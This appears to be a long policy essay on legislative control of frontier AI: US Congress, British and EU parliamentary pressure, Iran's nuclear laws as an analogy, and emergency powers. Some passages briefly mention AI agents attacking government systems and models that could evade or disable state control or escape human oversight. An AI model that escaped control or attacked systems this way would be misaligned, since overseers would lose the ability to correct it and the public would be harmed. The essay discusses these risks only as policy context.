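Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that they think the speed of AI development demands action. They have broad public support for doing something. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but the question was too general to show how many would accept a licensing system or a pause.

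The change will affect investigations first. Democrats will chair the committees, issue the subpoenas and choose the witnesses. The senators who had to request the review framework by letter will be able to demand it, although the administration can still resist. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for governing AI in October (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). As the likely chair, she could turn them into a bill and hold hearings on it without Republican agreement.

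Passing a law will be harder. Every bill that hasn't become law expires when the old Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and many more to override a veto.

Some Republicans may be persuadable. Moran has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI before the 2028 presidential election, with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trump might also accept parts of a bill that match what he is already doing. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. But Trump would lose the freedom to change that approach at will, and he has shown little sign of wanting to give that up.

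The most promising vehicle is probably another must-pass bill, such as the defense authorization for fiscal 2028, which Congress would normally finish in December 2027. If that bill included the SAFE AI Act as drafted, most of the act's requirements would start around June 2029, five months after Trump leaves office, which might make the bill easier for him to sign. Until then, apart from the emergency orders, outside testing would still depend mainly on state laws and on agreements between the administration and the companies.

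## Parliamentary pressure on AI rules in Britain and the European Union

The British government promised a law on frontier AI in 2024 and had a large enough majority in the House of Commons to pass one, but it had not published a bill by early December 2026. The European Union has had binding duties for developers of frontier models since August 2025. Three of its largest member states had resisted these duties, but they needed the European Parliament's agreement to pass the rest of the AI Act.

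### A promise that kept changing

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the promise that July. In September the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cited press reports of a bill that would make companies keep their voluntary safety promises and make what is now the AI Security Institute more independent. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies had promised to assess their models' risks, to say which risks would be intolerable and to plan what they would do if a model exceeded those limits.

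The plan was modest because it mostly held companies to promises they had already made. Even so, the Tony Blair Institute advised ministers not to rush. Researchers still disagreed about how to test the models, and some of the voluntary promises would be hard to turn into legal duties.

According to the House of Lords Library, the AI minister was still refining the proposals in March 2025. In June the Guardian reported that ministers had put off the short bill in favor of a more comprehensive one in the next parliamentary session. By December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was telling a Commons committee that she thought more about "specific areas where we may need to act" than about one big bill.

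*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the Labour Party conference in September 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in the article, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers that train on unlicensed material risk a civil lawsuit from its owners, but they can legally train on material they have licensed. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped part of its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

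### A hundred signatures

By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had joined a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, organized the campaign with backing from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), supporters included Des Browne, a former Labour defense secretary, and Jonathan Berry, Britain's first AI minister under the Conservatives. They blamed the delay in introducing rules on the US government's dislike of regulation, and wanted Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to show independence from it. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* lists mandatory testing standards and international limits on superintelligence among their demands.

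Officials answered that existing frameworks already regulated AI and that new rules could hinder innovation. Existing frameworks do cover AI's uses. For example, the medicines regulator oversees AI in healthcare, and the data protection regulator oversees how AI systems use personal information. But the campaign was about testing frontier models before their release and being able to stop the release, and no British regulator can do either.

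The signatures were also weak evidence of how members would vote. The two houses together have well over 1,000 members, and a Labour MP can sign a statement without defying the party.

In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, even members who were worried about superintelligence disagreed about what to do (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour peer Lord Hunt, who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked ministers to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, would have liked a moratorium but thought it impossible in the short term because the United States would block it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, another Conservative, feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or terrorists build superintelligence first. Lord Tarassenko, an independent, thought a moratorium unenforceable and asked instead for a consultation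 on whether to make companies open their models to the AI Security Institute.

The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the institute had tested more than 30 models by working closely with companies, and that this was the best way to proceed. She said she could not speculate about legislation.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Under the group's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system counts as superintelligence if it could seriously damage British security by overpowering, evading or disabling the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

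That definition avoids having to measure intelligence. Like the American bill to ban superintelligence, the draft also covers "precursors", of three kinds:

- **Resources.** Major suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it, how much and, where known, for what.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against making AI better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology without meaningful human direction.
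- **Accelerants.** Automated AI research, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI without a person approving each main stage, would be a crime.

Under the draft, a person who developed superintelligence could face a life sentence, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The home secretary could suspend a project, and in an emergency could order a company to stop for six months at a time even if it had broken no rule. The draft would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban, hold an international meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament each year on their progress.

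The limits on skills are the hardest part to defend. A model that programs better will usually be better at hacking too, so precautions strict enough to prevent hacking might also hold back programming. Under the draft, ministers would justify each precaution to Parliament, which would help, but the science of separating these skills is immature. The draft exempts work done wholly outside Britain, so it would matter a great deal to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but very little to most of its competitors.

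The bill had almost no chance of becoming law. Backbenchers' bills get 13 Fridays in a normal parliamentary session, and those that win a ballot go first. Once a bill has run out of debating time, a single member can usually block it by calling out "object". The government can give more time to a backbencher's bill it likes. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, such bills rarely pass because they lack time and government support. Members often propose them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

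By that standard the bill did reasonably well. Within a week it had prompted more than 70 MPs and peers to send the letter that Stan reported and Burnham's government rejected.

### Two committees ask for a law

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each house, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. Sobel chairs the committee, so the two initiatives were not independent, but Conservatives and Liberal Democrats also sit on it and its inquiry had been running since July 2025. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mainly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Its examples include sexualized deepfakes of women and girls and software that profiles prisoners. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate the others according to their risk.

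The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights also noted that no power existed to test models before release, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The government had two months to respond. The deadline passed in mid-November without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then published a report much closer to the promise of 2024. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), dated 18 November, found ten gaps in British protection. The government had no legal right to examine models and no power to halt a deployment, and companies had no duty to report incidents. The government also had too little control over models that companies use internally before release. The committee, which had a Labour chair and a Labour majority,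 said that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

By then "an AI bill" could mean several different laws. Rules on automated decisions could satisfy the human rights committee without addressing superintelligence, and the small bill of 2024 could pass without changing the prisoners' situation. Members who thought the government was too slow had not agreed on a single bill for it to pass.

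### Burnham's statement

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group mostly of Commons committee chairs that questions the prime minister a few times a year. He said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Self (2026), in *Burnham*). His proposed Manchester Compact, a political commitment, would have governments agree that humans must keep control.

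*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the government's domestic measures on AI. Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defenses and protecting public services such as schools and hospitals. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help in evaluating their models. The statement does not mention a frontier AI bill, and Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first.

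Burnham's language was much stronger than ministers had used in January, but the law had not changed. The government had retreated on legislation, because in 2024 it had promised to bind the companies by law and now it was asking them to act voluntarily. Two of the guardrails Burnham wants other countries to accept, prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers, correspond to gaps that the business committee had told him to close in Britain.

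Britain has a case for seeking international rules before passing its own. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a British statute might reach few of them, and a company that disliked it could release its models elsewhere. But a government can legislate to set an example. In the January debate Lord Hunt recalled the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos, when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. Britain made the limit law, and other countries adopted similar ones. The analogy slightly overstates Britain's influence over AI, because much of the early research on test-tube embryos took place in Britain, while most frontier AI research takes place elsewhere. Still, a government would argue more convincingly for compulsory checks on other countries' companies if it required them at home.

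### What moved the prime minister

Parliamentary pressure came well before Burnham's language changed, so it could have influenced him, but the reasons he gave suggest other influences. His office credited conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter sent the day before, in which the institute's leaders told him there were "no known methods" to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Burnham was speaking to the chairs of Parliament's committees and could easily have credited them with the idea.

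Other possible causes besides parliamentary pressure are also strong. Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had been in office for about four months. AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada, and hackers had just hit Britain's welfare department in an attack that Burnham thought AI had enabled. According to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the AI minister was advising people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks.

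Burnham set out an earlier version of his policy at the Labour conference in the early autumn, when he promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a global code that would capture its benefits while being "clear-eyed about its risks". The international plan came before the business committee's report, so the report can't have been its source. The September letter, Sobel's bill and the human rights report all came before the conference and may have helped put the subject in the speech. By November, the policy's emphasis had moved from benefits to keeping control. The institute's warning and the welfare attack explain that shift better than a committee report does.

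The strongest evidence against parliamentary influence is that Burnham put off a British law on AI, which was Parliament's most insistent demand. He did talk about danger, but scientists, companies and events all pushed him to do so.

Parliament did give Burnham an occasion to speak. A prime minister who has to answer committee chairs in public needs something to tell them, and members also kept raising the subject with ministers in other ways. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, had secured a debate on the subject in November. This pressure may have affected when Burnham spoke, and perhaps how firmly.

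### How the European Parliament gets a say

Like most EU laws, the AI Act and any change to it need the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. Each first adopts its own position and can rewrite the Commission's proposal. Negotiators from both then meet, with the Commission present, to agree on a single text.

A law normally passes the Council if 15 of the 27 countries vote for it and they have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four or more countries can block it if together they have more than 35 percent of the population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half, so they need only one more country, however small, to block a law.

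### The dispute over general-purpose models

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, sought to regulate AI by its use. A system that sorted job applications would carry heavy duties and a spam filter almost none. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many things and are built into other companies' products. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, the Council agreed on a position that would have left most of the details about such models for later. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, which put specific duties on the developers of these models.

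In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules of this kind. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. They argued that the danger came from how people used AI, and that duties on the underlying technology would slow European innovation. They also had companies to protect, as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were trying to compete with much richer American developers.

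Members of Parliament answered that a small company that builds a product on someone else's model can't inspect or repair that model. If the law put all the duties on the final product, the businesses least able to fix a problem would be responsible for it. Parliament's negotiators cut short one meeting that month because the governments had moved away from a compromise both sides had been discussing.

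The two institutions reached a deal in December, after three days of talks. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they made the models, summarize the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Many open models are subject to lighter duties. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk in a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July text of the American FRONTIER Act.

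In the November paper, the three governments wanted voluntary codes without penalties, but they had to accept legal duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The codes remained as one way for a company to show that it complies. President Emmanuel Macron criticized the rules within days of the deal, so France's position had evidently not changed.

Parliament deserves only part of the credit. Spain, which chaired the Council's side of the talks, had been working on a tiered system, the Commission supported one, and many other governments accepted it. France, Germany and Italy, which preferred codes of conduct, never showed that they had the fourth government they needed to block the law. To get its way, Parliament also had to accept exceptions to the ban it wanted on live facial recognition by the police in public places. Still, if the Council could have decided alone, the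 three governments would probably have obtained something much closer to their codes of conduct.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the AI Act and delay its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. European companies had been asking for a pause since the summer, and France and Germany called for a delay the day before the proposal. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Consumer and civil rights groups objected that people would go without protection because the authorities and industry had been slow.

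The European Parliament did not oppose delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, within an outer limit. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The Commission's proposal did not include the ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, caused an outcry by making large numbers of such images, some apparently of children. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban, and in March both Parliament and the Council put one in their negotiating positions. The amendment, which also delayed the high-risk duties, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would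 have started. The ban took effect on 2 December and also covers AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Since the governments wanted a ban too, it is poor evidence that Parliament won it from them in exchange for the delay. It does show that legislators can add measures to a bill that others are in a hurry to pass.

### Persuasion and consent

In each of these disputes, the advantage lay with whoever could better afford to have no agreement.

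| Dispute | Without an agreement | Who could better afford to wait |
|---|---|---|
| British frontier AI bill | testing stays voluntary | ministers |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | no AI Act | neither, as both wanted the law before the 2024 European elections |
| EU delay for high-risk systems, 2026 | the duties start on 2 August | Parliament |

Members of the European Parliament can hold out for better AI legislation at little risk, because no national government falls when the Parliament votes against the Council. In Britain, a member of the governing party who wants a frontier AI law has to embarrass colleagues to get it. The House of Commons still has more formal power, since it can pass any law and remove the government, whereas the European Parliament can't propose a bill.

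The European Parliament has much less power where its consent isn't needed, as its resolution on autonomous weapons showed. A parliament that can refuse may also not want to. In 2026 the European Parliament was in the strongest position of all, and most of its members voted to approve a delay.

British backbenchers have also tried to add AI rules to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government intends to pass. The bill tightens security rules for essential services and extends them to data centers. Sobel and ControlAI proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centers as a last resort in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* counts just over ten MPs in support. Burnham's office announced a different amendment on 30 November, which commits the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Sobel's amendment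 would pass only if ministers adopted it or if a few dozen more Labour members than have signed so far, and probably far more, voted against their own government.

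## Whether legislative control makes positions more cautious or more lasting

People who want legislatures to have more say over AI often claim that this would make states more cautious. They also claim that a position lasts longer once a legislature has approved it. The second claim has better evidence than the first.

### Restraint and its opposite

Legislatures have often held executives back. Congress halted nuclear tests in 1992, Turkey's parliament kept American troops out in 2003, and Belgium's parliament banned landmines and cluster munitions. But the US Senate also rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and Senator Sam Nunn used an arms control treaty to get a larger defense budget.

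It isn't always clear whether the legislature or the executive is being more cautious. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, recalls that President Barack Obama wanted to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay, but Congress stopped him by barring the Pentagon from spending money to transfer detainees. Members of Congress who feared what released detainees might do thought they were being careful, and so did officials who thought the prison helped terrorists recruit.

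Iran offers a clearer example of a parliament that pushed a reluctant government toward greater risk.

### Iran's law of 2020

Under a 2015 deal with six other countries, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent in return for sanctions relief. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits. By November 2020, Iran had about 12 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. But the stockpile was growing more slowly than before, and inspectors still had the extra access the deal gave them. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* suggests that the government was avoiding steps that might stop President-elect Joe Biden from rejoining the deal.

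On 27 November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist. Iran blamed Israel. Two days later, 232 of the 246 members of parliament present backed an urgent nuclear bill, according to Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020). The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers that can reject legislation, approved it on 2 December. The English text in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* required Iran to:

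- produce at least 120 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent every year, starting immediately;
- install at least 1,000 advanced centrifuges within three months and start enriching with them;
- open a uranium metal plant within five months;
- end inspections that went beyond its basic safeguards agreement after two months, unless the other parties restored its banking and oil trade.

Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties. With further enrichment, 120 kilograms would provide about half the material needed for a bomb.

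President Hassan Rouhani said the law would harm diplomacy and refused to sign it, so the speaker of parliament had it published without him (Yeni Şafak, *Parliament head declares passage of nuclear law in Iran*, 2020). The government was still delaying in late December, and its atomic energy chief complained that parliament had provided no money (Esfandiari, *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law*, 2020). Iran nevertheless began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021, a step that Rouhani's government had not endorsed, according to USIP, an American research institute. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. To soften this, the government agreed to keep camera recordings for the inspectors for up to three months, and members of parliament accused it of breaking the law.

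There is strong evidence that parliament changed the elected government's policy. Rouhani had publicly opposed these steps, but Iran took them anyway, close to the law's deadlines. According to IranWire, he later told his cabinet that without the law the sanctions would have ended in March 2021. He was about to leave office, however, and had reason to blame parliament. The law also limited the deals Iran could accept. By July 2021, a committee of Iran's top security body had reportedly concluded that the framework negotiated in Vienna did not fully comply with the law (Daily Sabah, 2021).

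It is less certain that parliament changed what the Iranian state would have done. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had the final say over nuclear policy. The law's first article cited conditions he had set for the 2015 deal, and he was still defending the law in 2024, according to JURIST's *Iran supreme leader defends law stalling nuclear talks* (2024). The Washington Institute's *Iran’s New Nuclear Law* called the law "as much theater as reality" because parliament had a relatively small role in foreign policy. Khamenei may have wanted parliament to pressure Washington while the president kept talking.

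Rouhani's government also escalated on its own. In April 2021, after sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant, it announced enrichment to 60 percent, above the 20 percent the law had ordered. Because the Guardian Council had barred thousands of candidates, including many reformists, from the 2020 parliamentary election, parliament's vote for the law is a poor guide to what a freely elected parliament would have done.

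### The law of 2025

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. On 25 June, 221 of the 223 members of parliament present voted to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law a week later. The constitution required him to sign it, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*.

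The law let Iran's Supreme National Security Council decide when the conditions for resuming cooperation were met, according to the IAEA (2025). The president chairs that council, and its decisions need the supreme leader's approval. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said the next day that Iran remained in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would channel its cooperation through the council (The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025)).

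In September, Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran terminated it on 20 November. Nuclear Engineering International links the agreement's collapse to the return of UN sanctions. The same law was in force throughout, so it can't explain why Iran first agreed to inspections and then refused them.

The attacks explain the loss of access at least as well as the law does. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing began and decided to withdraw its inspectors by the end of June, before the law took effect. A second war began in February 2026. By June 2026, inspectors had returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant but had no access to Iran's other declared facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the first attacks, but the agency could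 no longer verify where it was.

Iranian officials now cite the law when they turn inspectors away. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, calls it the sole criterion for damaged sites. In November 2026 a senior member of parliament called the IAEA's request to visit them "entirely unreasonable", according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Tehran rejects IAEA’s ‘entirely unreasonable’ inspection of bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). A law like this lets officials who would refuse anyway say they are only obeying it.

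Eslami also argues that inspections would show Iran's enemies how much damage they had done. Keeping inspectors out may reduce the danger of another attack on Iran, but it increases the danger to other countries from an undetected weapons program.

### What a veto protects

Requiring a legislature's consent makes the default harder to change. This restrains a state if its troops stay home by default, but it can also keep a country out of a treaty that would limit its weapons. AI companies can usually release models unless a law stops them, so they can keep doing so if the legislature can't agree.

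Legislators' own opinions also matter, and they can make positions more or less cautious. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws, and the Senate refused. In 2026 members of Congress wanted tighter controls on chip exports than Trump did, but many wanted to win a race with China rather than slow AI down.

### Why consent might make a promise last

The political scientist Lisa Martin made the best-known argument that legislatures make commitments more credible. Alm and Burkhart's review of her 2000 book *Democratic Commitments* sets out four hypotheses. Legislatures seek a formal role in international cooperation when they disagree with the executive, and executives can't avoid their influence by changing the form of an agreement. A formal role makes the country's promises more credible, which leads to more cooperation.

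Martin's argument depends on the legislature's power to obstruct an agreement after it is signed. Most agreements need money, new laws or both, so even a legislature that had no say in the negotiations has this power. If legislators take part early, the executive learns what they will support, and other governments have more reason to believe the country will keep its promise.

Her evidence includes American food aid, where attempts to make long-term commitments failed without support from Congress. She also found that countries whose parliaments took part early in European Union (EU) negotiations, such as Denmark, were better at carrying out what they had agreed. But Denmark may have done so because it had an efficient civil service. Governments that answer to strong legislatures may also promise less to begin with. Between 1815 and 2003, alliances among democracies were more likely than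 others to promise consultation rather than military help.

The growth of nonbinding agreements since Martin wrote counts against her claim that executives can't avoid legislative influence. But the Iran deal supports her claim about credibility, because Trump could abandon Obama's political commitment without asking Congress.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012 stayed in force. Treaties approved by two-thirds of the Senate lasted longer than comparable executive agreements based on a statute. Congress had usually authorized those executive agreements in broad terms beforehand, without voting on each one. This suggests that agreements tend to last longer when the legislature's approval is specific and hard to get, but the study doesn't compare agreements that had legislative approval with agreements that had none.

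Treaties may last for reasons other than legislative consent. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that presidents accept the difficulty of the treaty procedure to signal that they intend to comply. If so, presidents may choose the procedure for promises that would have lasted anyway. Koremenos (2019) points out that Nyarko measures durability by whether an agreement still appears in the State Department's list of treaties in force. An agreement can stay on that list for years while a country neglects it.

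Senate consent also doesn't stop a president from leaving a treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Neither president asked the Senate, which had approved both treaties by large majorities. A president can't repeal a statute without Congress.

### The repeal of Biden's AI order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required regular reports, but never finalized it.

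Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in a document that also canceled dozens of Biden's other actions. He did not need a vote in Congress to do this. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order. Some of the government's testing work survived, because the Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months.

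Repealing a statute requires majorities in both chambers of Congress and usually 60 senators to end debate. In 2017, Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and still failed to repeal Obama's health care law, after promising to do so for seven years.

But a president can leave a statute in place and not enforce it. On the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law against TikTok for 75 days. Congress had passed the law by large majorities in 2024, and the Supreme Court had upheld it three days before Trump's order. It required the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business or lose access to the US market. Trump extended the pause repeatedly until a joint venture took over most of the American business in January 2026. The statute probably kept pressure on the owner to sell, since a ban remained possible, but Trump controlled when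 it would be enforced.

A frontier AI law could also go unenforced, and a year without enforcement might matter more for AI than it did for TikTok because models change so quickly. A lasting law can also preserve a mistake. Iran's 2020 law was still an obstacle to a nuclear agreement after Rouhani had left office, and an AI law with a badly chosen threshold could be just as hard to correct.

### The case for executive primacy

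Some scholars think legislatures are the wrong bodies to manage fast-moving dangers. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that Congress and the courts are "continually behind the pace of events". The executive employs specialists, can act in hours and can use secret information. Congress knows this, so it gives the executive broad powers, especially in a crisis. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, they see this pattern after the September 2001 terrorist attacks and in the 2008 financial crisis.

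Posner and Vermeule think that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does. Posner, in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, adds that Congress can formally take back the powers it has delegated. But he prefers action to gridlock, and he expects new statutes limiting presidential power to erode as those of the 1970s did. The War Powers Resolution supports that prediction.

Huq replies by pointing to September 2008, when Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and begged for Congress to act, because the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority. Paulson had the expertise and faced a real emergency, but he couldn't rescue the banks without a statute. The House rejected the first version of the rescue on 29 September, and Congress passed a revised one four days later.

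Posner and Vermeule answer that Congress was still reacting to events and to the executive's proposals. Huq argues more broadly that law and politics work together. Members of Congress could bargain with Paulson because he legally needed their votes, and Obama's opponents could keep Guantánamo open because they controlled its funding. *A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, similarly argues that Congress still shapes what agencies do by setting budgets and authorizing programs.

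The case for letting the executive lead is strongest when a threat is sudden, such as a model attacking computer networks. It is weaker for deciding which models need testing or how much risk is acceptable, because a legislature can debate those questions before an emergency. Executive speed also does not guarantee caution, as the Trump administration showed when it dropped Biden's reporting duty in a day.

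The executive's advantage in expertise is also smaller for AI than for nuclear weapons. Governments designed their own warheads, but they depend on companies for much of what they know about frontier models.

### How AI differs from weapons

Private companies build frontier AI, and a president usually needs a statute to compel them, so legislatures have more formal power over AI than over weapons. The exceptions can be large, as with the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026. Companies also control their test results, which weakens a legislature that has no right to see them.

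Legislatures are also stronger because ordinary domestic law can reach much of the AI industry. Any state or country with a large enough market can set conditions for the companies that sell there, whereas Congress can't limit Russian missiles without a treaty. California's frontier AI law, for example, took effect in January 2026 without any international agreement. Such laws reach foreign companies only if those companies want to sell in that market, and they do little about foreign governments' own AI projects.

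The pace of change in AI weakens legislatures. The research group METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would double twice more during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay. Technical thresholds also go out of date. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, although its developers had used far less computing power than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. By contrast, New START's limit on warheads still meant much the same when the treaty expired in February 2026 as when Obama signed it in 2010.

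Companies' election spending probably weakens legislatures most when they try to pass strict rules. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections. It favored light national rules over separate state ones. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's frontier AI bill as a state legislator. Some members who haven't been targeted may also avoid the subject to keep such a group out of their own races.

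The money did not all support one side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Such money can also influence the executive. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a group that supports Trump. By comparison, few economic interest groups lobby on nuclear treaties.

Public opinion, by contrast, favors caution. In a Gallup poll from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Because the question mentioned this tradeoff, the answer is more informative than general support for "guardrails". In another 2025 poll, by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever.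 The institute campaigns for such limits, which may have influenced its choice of questions.

These majorities strengthen a legislature that wants to regulate only if enough people vote on the issue. Voters who want slower AI may still choose candidates for other reasons, while a company with billions of dollars at stake will follow every amendment.

### Emergency powers that expire

A legislature can deal with the need for speed by granting powers in advance. It defines what counts as an emergency and lets the executive act at once when one occurs, but the power ends on a set date unless members renew it. The 2008 US financial rescue law worked partly like this, releasing $700 billion in stages and ending the Treasury's authority to make new commitments in October 2010.

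An expiry date makes the legislature look at the evidence again. Vermeule (2008) asks whether executives receive more power in emergencies than they would from a legislature that rationally updated its view of the risk as evidence came in. Members who vote soon after an attack know little about how long the danger will last. They will know more a year later if the law also requires the executive to report what it has done.

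Renewal can become routine, though. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave ministers powers for two years and required the House of Commons to review most of them every six months. The Commons renewed them each time, by 330 votes to 24 at the first review. The votes still made ministers defend the powers in public, and ministers let some of the powers lapse early.

Emergency powers last much longer if the president can renew them alone. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can extend an emergency every year without a vote, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end one over a veto. The emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force. A law granting emergency powers over AI would therefore have to require a vote in Congress for renewal, or the president could keep the powers indefinitely.

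Expiry creates a different danger when the emergency order protects people. If the executive had blocked a model because it could escape human control, and Congress then failed to agree on an extension, the company could release the model without fixing the problem. A law could avoid this by ending the executive's power to issue new orders after, say, two years unless Congress voted to renew it, while keeping existing orders in force until a court or an independent reviewer found that the developer had dealt with the risk.
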